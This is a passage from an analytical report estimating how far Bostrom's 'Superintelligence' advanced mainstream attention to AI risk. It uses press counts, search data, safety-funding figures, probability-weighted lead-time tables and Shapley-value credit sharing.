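Readers' accounts show that *Superintelligence* influenced some people, but not how much attention AI risk would have received without it. Figures on articles, searches and spending are better evidence of that. None of the available figures show a clear jump in the summer of 2014, although most are too coarse to show one.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

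*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) has the longest series. Fast and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had set up the AAAI panel, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot". They found over 8,000 paragraphs and paid three people to read each one and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was loss of control, which they illustrated with the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

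The share of articles that mentioned AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't know why, but they note that neural networks had started to work well and that a front-page story had covered the AAAI panel. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years.

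This is good evidence that the newspaper took more interest in AI risk, but weak evidence that the book was the cause. The figures are yearly, and the 2014 figure combines the six months before the book came out, which included DeepMind's sale and the Hawking op-ed, with the six months after. Fast and Horvitz also found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. If the newspaper would have printed 20 such articles in 2015 without the book, chance alone would often change the count by four or five, so nobody could detect three or four extra articles due to the book.

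The labels are also rough, because one reader's vote was enough to label a paragraph. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A review of the film *Ex Machina*, released in early 2015, would presumably count as a mention of losing control whether or not the reviewer had heard of Bostrom.

Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control followed much the same trend on Reddit, so the trend did not just reflect the choices of one newspaper's editors, though Reddit users may have been discussing the same news.

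### Other press counts

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database for articles containing both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, but the number only really began to rise around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, where she credits the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with putting the phrase "on the media map" in 2012.

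Nerlich reports no surge in 2014, even though Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" and this search might be expected to favour him. But the search misses much of what people said that year. Musk spoke of an "existential threat" and Hawking of the end of the human race, and the search would not find an article that quoted only those words.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used a broader search, for *Wall Street Journal* articles that combine a term for AI with a term for risk. Their share of the newspaper was low before 2016 and still only 0.31% in 2016, two years after the book came out, even though the search covered any risk from AI, including fraud and lost jobs. The share reached 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. Shen also sorted the articles by type of risk. Misuse, misinformation, privacy and economic harm each had enough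 recurring coverage to track from day to day, but failures of AI safety did not.

Other researchers also found rapid growth in AI news after 2014. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that AI became ubiquitous in four American and British publications in the mid-2010s, while the tone grew more critical. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), about 40% of the mentions of AI that Brantner and Saurwein found for 1991–2018 came from 2018 alone. Nguyen and Hekman also found that one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample. When a few journalists write so much of the coverage, the number of articles can change because one of them reads a book or changes jobs.

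### Searches, page views and citations

Google Trends follows the public's interest month by month, but only in relative terms. Google sets the busiest period at 100 and scales the rest to it, as AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) explains. On a chart that includes the years after ChatGPT, a rise in 2014 could be too small to see. From OpenAI's founding until ChatGPT came out, Americans usually searched for the company less often than for Blockbuster Video, a retailer that had closed in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*

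It is also hard to tell what causes a jump in searches. In 2025, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June and fell back on 2 August. One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* was a European Commission consultation, but that began on 6 June, the day after searches rose.

Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AGI dates from 1 May 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, so its page views can't show what happened when the book came out. The same timeline lists the number of Google Scholar results for "artificial intelligence safety" by year, which rose by 15% between 2012 and 2014, 16% between 2014 and 2016, and 37% between 2016 and 2018. Papers take time to write, so the faster growth after 2016 could be a delayed effect of the book. But the search also returns 683 results for 1980, few of which can be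 about AI risk.

### Spending on AI safety

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly working to reduce the risk from superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and at MIRI. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and from companies whose researchers were starting to work on the problem. In 2016 it came from companies, especially DeepMind, and from the Future of Life Institute's grants.

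Spending lags behind funding decisions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded those grants in July 2015, but AI Impacts assumes that the recipients spent nothing until 2016, because money moves slowly through universities. The company figures are also rough because they are based on an assumed cost of $300,000 a year per researcher. Someone who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore seem to add ten times as much to the field while doing similar work. The series starts in 2014, so it can't show whether spending was already doubling every year before the book.

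Spending over the three years came to $11.6 million. If it had stayed at the 2014 level, it would have totaled $5.25 million, so growth accounts for the other $6.3 million. Unless spending would have fallen without *Superintelligence*, at most that growth, or about 55% of the total, can have depended on the book.

### Which rises came after the book

| Rise | Timing relative to July 2014 | What had just happened |
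|---|---|---|
| AI articles in the *New York Times*, from late 2009 | More than four years before | Progress in neural networks; the AAAI panel |
| "Existential risk" in the British press, 2012 | About two years before | News of CSER |
| AI safety spending, 2015 | 6–17 months after | The book; warnings by Musk and Hawking; Puerto Rico |
| AI safety spending, 2016 | 18–29 months after | FLI's grants; hiring by companies |
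| "Existential risk" and AI in the English-language press, from about 2017 | At least two and a half years after | AlphaGo; advances in machine learning |
| AI-risk articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, after 2022 | More than eight years after | ChatGPT |

The book can't have caused the rise in AI news that began in 2009, and the rises after 2016 had more obvious causes. That leaves two possible effects of the book: the growth in spending in 2015 and 2016, and any change in press coverage in late 2014. No published count shows that coverage month by month.

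### Why comparing before and after fails

Even perfect monthly figures would not show how much the book changed mainstream attention. Comparing the first half of 2014 with the first half of 2015 would credit the book with the effects of Musk's and Hawking's warnings and of the Puerto Rico conference.

Statisticians can sometimes separate overlapping causes, but they need some periods in which one is present and the other is absent. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, before Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, and it stayed on sale, so the figures can't show how newspapers would have treated his remark without the book.

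Looking at much shorter periods, such as the week after the book came out or the week after Hawking's interview, would capture a sudden burst of headlines. But it would miss people like Holden Karnofsky, who waited months to see whether experts would rebut the book. It would also credit Musk with any coverage of his August tweet, though the tweet recommended Bostrom's book.

Commentators at the time also grouped the causes together. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* attributed the media's interest to recent comments by Musk and Hawking "as well as a new book" by Bostrom.

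### What others have concluded

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the book's effect in months or as a percentage, but several writers have given general opinions about it. The University of Oxford made the largest claim, that the book "sparked a worldwide debate about the dangers of unsafe AI". Hawking, Russell and Musk had already started that debate when the book came out.

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2016) tried to explain why mainstream researchers had begun to sound like MIRI within two and a half years. He thought the book had triggered a large increase in the number of people willing to express concern, because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite. He gave a smaller share of the credit to MIRI for moving closer to mainstream machine learning. As a past donor to MIRI, he knew the field well, and he was mildly disappointed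 that the book had so little effect on people who were already interested. His opinion fits what Karnofsky and others reported, but he didn't ask whether Musk's warnings or the Puerto Rico conference would have made people just as willing to speak without the book.

Later historians are more cautious. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) says the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding, and names the deep learning revolution as a joint cause. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) describes 2014–2018 mainly as a series of warnings by prestigious people from outside AI. That description fits Hawking and Musk, and to some extent Bostrom.

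In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe attributed the book's impact to its clear explanation of the problem. If they were right, Musk's and Hawking's short warnings were a poor substitute for the book. Russell's own essays would have been a better substitute, but fewer people read them.

### An estimate of the lead time

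The estimates below are original to this report and based on judgements about the evidence in the earlier sections. Readers who disagree with a number can substitute their own.

Suppose that *Superintelligence* raised attention to a new level as soon as it came out in July 2014, and that without the book, some later event would have raised it to the same level. The lead time is the number of months between July 2014 and that event.

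| Event that would have done the same | Date | Lead time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings by Musk and Hawking | October 2014 onwards | 3 months | 30% |
| Puerto Rico conference, open letter and Musk's gift | January 2015 | 6 months | 35% |
| AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 20 months | 20% |
| Tegmark's *Life 3.0* | August 2017 | 37 months | 10% |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 100 months | 5% |

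Musk and Hawking would probably have spoken up anyway. But without a longer explanation to turn to, reporters might have dropped the subject, as they seem to have done after the op-ed.

The Puerto Rico conference gets the highest probability because it would very likely have gone ahead and it produced signatures from the leaders of the field. AlphaGo had a far larger audience, but the match raised expectations of AI more than fear of it. *Life 3.0* was the next book on the subject by a writer of Bostrom's standing. It seems unlikely that mainstream attention would have come only with ChatGPT, since DeepMind, FLI and Musk were all active before July 2014, and a delay that long would have required all three to lose the public's interest.

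The first two probabilities add up to 65%, so the median lead time is six months. The mean is much longer:

0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 37 + 0.05 × 100 = 15.7 months

Almost a third of this comes from the ChatGPT row, which has a probability of only 5%. Raising that probability to 10% and lowering Puerto Rico's to 30% would give a mean of 20.4 months and the same median.

The two other sets of probabilities below show how much the answer can change. The sceptic thinks Musk and Hawking would probably have been enough, while the admirer thinks their warnings would have faded without a serious book behind them.

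| View | Musk and Hawking | Puerto Rico | AlphaGo | *Life 3.0* | ChatGPT | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 55% | 30% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 3 months | 7.9 months |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6 months | 15.7 months |
| Admirer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20 months | 23.8 months |

The median moves in jumps because the table allows only five dates. Moving 16 percentage points from Puerto Rico to AlphaGo would raise the median from 6 months to 20, but the mean by only about two months. Attention would also have grown between these events, so the true answer can lie anywhere between the table's dates.

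These lead times are probably somewhat too long, because they count from July 2014 and the book's effect came later. Musk recommended it in August, but Gates and Altman did not praise it publicly until early 2015. If the effect took three months on average, every lead time is three months shorter, and the middle view gives a median of 3 months and a mean of 12.7. The best single estimate is that the book brought mainstream attention forward by roughly three to six months, with perhaps a one-in-three chance that it did so by more than a year.

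### An estimate of the size

The book may also have increased the amount of attention. One way to estimate the increase is to divide the attention of 2014–2016 by what prompted it, then ask how much of each part would have disappeared without the book. The shares are guesses, since no published count divides the coverage this way.

| What prompted the attention | Share of all attention | Lost without the book: low | Middle | High |
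|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book itself, and Bostrom's talks and interviews | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Musk, Gates and Altman, and the money and projects that followed | 35% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Russell, Puerto Rico and other work by AI researchers | 20% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| DeepMind, the op-ed, Hawking and AlphaGo | 35% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **7%** | **18%** | **37%** |

Even in the high case, some of the attention in the first row would have remained without the book, because Bostrom would still have given talks and editors would have filled some of the space with other people's warnings.

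In the middle case, a little under a fifth of the attention depended on the book. This means the book raised attention by about 23%, since the increase is measured against the smaller total there would have been without it. The increase is 7% in the low case and 58% in the high case.

The total depends most on the assumption about how much Musk would have done without the book. Changing only his row from the low to the high figure adds almost 16 points, while no other row can add more than about five. The evidence on Musk is mixed, since he was worried before the book came out, but his detailed arguments and his gift for research came after it.

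The estimates of size and lead time can be checked against each other. AI safety spending roughly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. If attention in general grew at that rate, being 23% larger is equivalent to being about three and a half months ahead (2^(3.5/12) ≈ 1.22), and the high case is equivalent to about eight months. This agrees well with the estimated lead time of three to six months, but it mostly shows that the two estimates are consistent, because both depend on the same judgment about Musk and the Puerto Rico conference.

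### Sharing the credit among several causes

These estimates measure the book's effect by removing it and leaving everything else in place. When a result has more than one sufficient cause, as with the bridge in the first section, this method can give none of them credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Neither gets any credit, because the other would still have invented it.

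The method can also give too much credit. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project fails if either gift is missing, so Alice and Bob can each claim all 15 units, 30 in total.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. A cause's share of the credit is the amount it adds when the causes arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit, and so do Alice and Bob.

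The same calculation can be done for the book and all the other channels, with those channels treated as one cause. Let attention be 100 with both and 80 without the book, which is close to the middle case above. Suppose it would have been 50 with the book but without the other channels, and 10 with neither.

| Order | Added by the book | Added by the other channels |
|---|---|---|
| Book first | 50 − 10 = 40 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
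| Other channels first | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 60 |

Together, the book and the other channels add 90 points. Removing the book lowers the total by 20 points and removing the other channels lowers it by 50, which accounts for only 70 of the 90. The Shapley values are 30 for the book and 60 for the other channels, which add up to 90. The book's Shapley value is higher than 20 because the book could have produced part of the other channels' effect if they had been missing.

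The Shapley value depends on how the causes are grouped. Suppose the book and the other channels could each have produced all the attention alone. Counted as two causes, they get half the credit each. If Musk, Hawking, Russell and DeepMind are counted as four separate causes, each sufficient alone, the book's share falls to a fifth, even though the facts are the same. The Shapley value also ignores dates, and the other channels were already active when the book came out. Something like the Shapley value would suit someone dividing a prize among the people who spread concern about AI risk, but anyone asking what would have happened without the book needs the figure of 20.

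### Separate answers for the four audiences

The overall figures hide large differences. The estimates below use the same method for each audience, with the low and high cases in brackets.

| Audience | Likely lead time | Share of 2014–2016 attention that depended on the book |
|---|---|---|
| General press | About 3 months | 15% (5–30%) |
| AI researchers | 0–3 months | 10% (5–25%) |
| Technology leaders | About 6 months | 25% (10–50%) |
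| Funders | About 6 months | 20% (5–40%) |

The book was easiest to replace in the press, because Musk, Hawking and AlphaGo would all have made news without Bostrom. It probably contributed more to long articles than to the number of headlines.

The book made the least difference to timing among AI researchers, because the Puerto Rico conference and progress in machine learning did not depend on it. It may have helped by giving them something respectable to argue about, which is why the high case reaches 25%.

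The range is widest for technology leaders because the book's effect on them depends heavily on how it affected a few readers. The effect was small if Musk and Altman would have acted the same way without the book, but if it persuaded either of them to speak out, it also influenced the people who listened to them.

For funders, 20% of the spending in 2014–2016 is about $2.3 million, or a little over a third of the growth since 2014. This may understate the book's possible effect on funding, because Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority only in May 2016 and gave most of its money after the period ended. In 2024 it provided $63.6 million of the $111.2 million that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted. Karnofsky would probably have made the same decision without the book, but a year's delay would have mattered more to the field than all the money the book added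 to its budgets by 2016.
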